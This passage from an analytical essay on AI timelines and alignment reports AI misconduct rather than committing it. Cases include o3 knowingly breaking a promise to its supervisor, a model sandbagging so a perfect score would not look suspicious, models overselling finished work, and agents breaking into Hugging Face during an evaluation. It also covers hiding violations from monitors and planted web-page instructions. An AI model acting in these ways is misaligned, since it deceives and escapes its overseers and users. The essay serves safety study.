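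Todd judges the company leaders more kindly, concluding that they were a little too optimistic while nearly everyone else was much too pessimistic. He suggests that readers would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months. The agents Altman predicted fit this rule, since they became everyday tools for many programmers in 2026. Insiders also plausibly have an advantage, because they see models and training results months before the public does.

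However, somebody who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. Progress was exceptionally fast in the 18 months Todd reviewed, and a review of a slow period might have ranked the same people last. Correctly predicting what AI would still be bad at would be more impressive, but insiders have a worse record there, as Altman's misjudgement of the software industry shows.

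Todd's rule also has two possible readings for longer forecasts. Company leaders may be up to a year late whatever they predict, or things may take up to three times as long as they say. If a leader expects AGI in two years, it would take at most three years on the first reading and six on the second, both within a decade. If the leader expects it in five years, the limits are six and fifteen years. Eighteen months of data can't show which reading is right. Even the second may allow too little time, since Simon's twenty-year forecast is still unfulfilled after sixty-one years.

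## Whether a general learner would also be aligned

Nearly all the evidence on timelines concerns whether and when general AI will arrive. The chance of *aligned* general AI by 2036 is the chance that general AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it is aligned if it does. Someone who puts the first at 60% and the second at 50% should put the chance of both at 30%.

The second probability may also depend on the date. Developers who reach general AI in 2028 will have had less time to learn how to align it than developers who reach it in 2035. The numbers in this table are invented to show how much the date could matter.

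| General AI arrives | Chance that it is aligned | Probability in a slow forecast | Probability in a fast forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 2029–2031 | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| 2032–2036 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| By the end of 2036 | – | 50% | 70% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives a 30% chance of aligned general AI in the slow forecast and 29% in the fast one. The chance of *misaligned* general AI rises from 20% in the slow forecast to 41% in the fast one. With these numbers, someone who switches from the slow forecast to the fast one should become much more worried and no more confident in the full claim.

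Faster arrival could also help, because a general AI built in 2028 would probably resemble present models, which researchers partly understand, while one built in 2035 might work quite differently. Misalignment can delay general AI by making agents too unreliable to do research, but a misaligned AI that behaves well whenever somebody checks its work could still arrive on schedule.

### An experiment on whom models try to please

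Reinforcement learning relies on a grader, the automated process that scores each attempt. A model can get high scores by trying to do what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way.

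The researchers, from the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what two parties want. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference, so the model couldn't simply imitate one.
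3. They gave both copies the same task. If a model follows its grader, the first copy should be less honest than the second. If it follows OpenAI's leadership, the first copy should be more honest.

The swap is necessary because a well-meaning model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, as happened in early versions of the experiment. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might suspect a test and choose what it thought the testers wanted.

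In the main honesty task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often the model broke this promise early and late in one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
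| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript the researchers picked out, the late version writes "This is explicit deception" and then goes ahead. A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same widening gap.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though in those documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. So this model might behave very well for a developer whose grader was right about everything, but problems would start where the grader was mistaken or absent.

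Højmark and colleagues also tested models from four stages of the same run on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear in some sets and small or uncertain in others, including a set of agentic programming exercises.

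To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. In the other, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had less thoroughly learned to cheat.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. It also doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, since that model went through safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, so the tendency may appear only after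 a lot of it. It may also depend on how OpenAI trains its models.

Newer models show similar behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about grading. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that accessed the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

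### Why training for generality might make this worse

On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so developers can try to remove those pressures instead of treating each symptom. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

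Suppose a developer trains a model on a million practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, the model gets 100,000 attempts to learn the habits that suit each one, but with 10,000 kinds it gets only 100. The habit of working out what the grader will check can be rewarded on every kind of task, so it gets up to a million chances in either case. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reached a similar conclusion. Even when a model was very unlikely to reason about reward at the start, enough variety in its training made that reasoning dominant by the end.

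Training on varied tasks is one of the main ways developers try to make models more general. This variety should favour both seeking reward and sincerely trying to do what the user wants, because both habits work on nearly every kind of task. Which habit spreads may depend on how often the grader makes mistakes, because reward-seeking models gain more from those mistakes than sincere models do.

Punishing violations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for completion, loses 40 points if caught, and can finish only by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule loses 2 points on average. If the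 agent learns to hide violations better and the monitor catches only 20%, breaking the rule gains 2 points on average, so more training can make the agent less safe.

Baum argues that separate alignment training may not help enough, because an agent that can recognise it may learn to follow the rules there and ignore them during ordinary tasks. But this argument is about which behaviour earns the most reward, and models don't always find that behaviour. A model that never breaks a rule during training will never be rewarded for breaking it. The Olmo 3 result shows that the incentive can exist without the model responding to it.

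### What agents have done on real computers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is close to what Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking.

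In a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents' task is to attack things, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent filing expenses would do anything similar. But it shows that capable agents can act together on a large scale against their developer's wishes, and that a company can fail to stop them in time.

Computer-use agents can also do harm without pursuing any goal of their own. They sometimes follow commands they find on web pages, so an attacker can plant one there, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude that works in a browser in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, or 11.2% with added safeguards. Newer models may well do much better, but an agent that resists 99% of planted instructions and meets 100 of them in a year still has a 63% chance of obeying at least one.

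With harmful requests, the agent knows who is asking and should still refuse. An agent that helps its user commit fraud follows the user's intentions but violates the developer's, so a test has to specify whose intentions come first. An agent with a low failure rate on either kind of test would be much safer to use, but the result is weak evidence that it would behave the same way unobserved, because a reward-seeking agent would also try to do well on a test that somebody is scoring.

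### Whether present good behaviour will last

Many people at AI companies think present models are fairly well aligned. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, takes this view of most current models. Its author would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a typical person would. But the author doesn't think this shows that future models will be aligned.

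Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that present models aren't smart enough to hide their scheming from anyone who reads their written reasoning, unless developers train them to. Nobody has seen them plot to take over the world, although their training data includes the idea, so he asks why they would suddenly start. He wrote this before the Hugging Face incident, which was far from such a plot but makes the record less reassuring.

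Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment work at Anthropic, makes a more cautious case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. The first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning worried him because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests and o3 "lies a lot". Some researchers had expected this kind of training to make models deceptive and lead them to pursue goals of their own. Even so, Leike thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable.

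Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes that present models are aligned. It says that AIs oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. These faults occur mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, which are also the kind of work a general learner would mostly do. We would expect this pattern if models had learned to satisfy a grader, because a poor result is easier to pass off as a good one when the task is large.

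According to Patel, one important question in Kokotajlo and Erdil's November debate was how well AIs would treat people once they were far more numerous and capable than humans, and how much it matters that current AIs seem "pretty nice". Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially.

The good behaviour of present models is evidence that a general learner would also be aligned, just as constant lying or sabotage by most of them would be evidence against it. But nearly all of this good behaviour comes from models that people could supervise and shut down. An aligned general AI also has to behave well when people can do neither, and the o3 experiment gives a specific reason why it might not.

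### Whether alignment will be ready in time

The AI Futures Project thinks companies are not on track to align the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) it expects in 2027. Lifland and colleagues consider a misaligned SAR especially dangerous because the company would use it to build its successors. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, is also worried. According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

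Several approaches together could still have better odds than any one of them. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But their failures are probably related, because better graders, monitoring and safety testing all depend on somebody recognising bad behaviour. An AI that could hide its bad behaviour well enough might defeat all three.

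Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if everyone moves as fast as possible. This 50% presumably covers a longer period, since Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within the year at only about one in three.

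He also doubts that a company could simply slow down when it saw trouble. If its security were too weak, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can prevent such theft.

The chance that general AI is aligned also depends on what people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends strongly on effort, and could fall to 7% with significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.

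### Letting AI do the alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

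OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after both leaders left in May 2024. The four years would have ended in July 2027, and researchers still don't know how to align a superintelligence. Leike continued the work at Anthropic, where he told TIME that smaller, trusted models would increasingly help to align larger ones. Christiano's interview with Patel ends with a similar hope, that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

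Leike's main argument in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours is that evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. If so, people could get a lot of help from AI without trusting it completely. Højmark and colleagues had to train 144 altered versions of o3 for their tests of coding style alone. Agents could plausibly help by running many more such experiments, looking for mistakes in graders, and building cheaper monitors.

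Evaluation is harder for the questions that matter most. Evaluators can't directly observe how a model will behave once it is more capable than they are, so they have to judge from arguments and experiments on weaker models. A reward-seeking researcher would be good at making both look convincing. Models' poor results at designing AI evaluations also count against the plan, because designing them is a large part of alignment research.

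Under the plan, each generation of AI only has to be trustworthy enough to help align the next, so nobody has to align a superintelligence in one step. If each step had a 90% chance of success and nobody corrected any failures, the chance of getting through five steps would be 59%. Researchers might find and repair many failures if the generations came a year apart, but if all five arrived in one year, the AIs would have to do most of the checking themselves.
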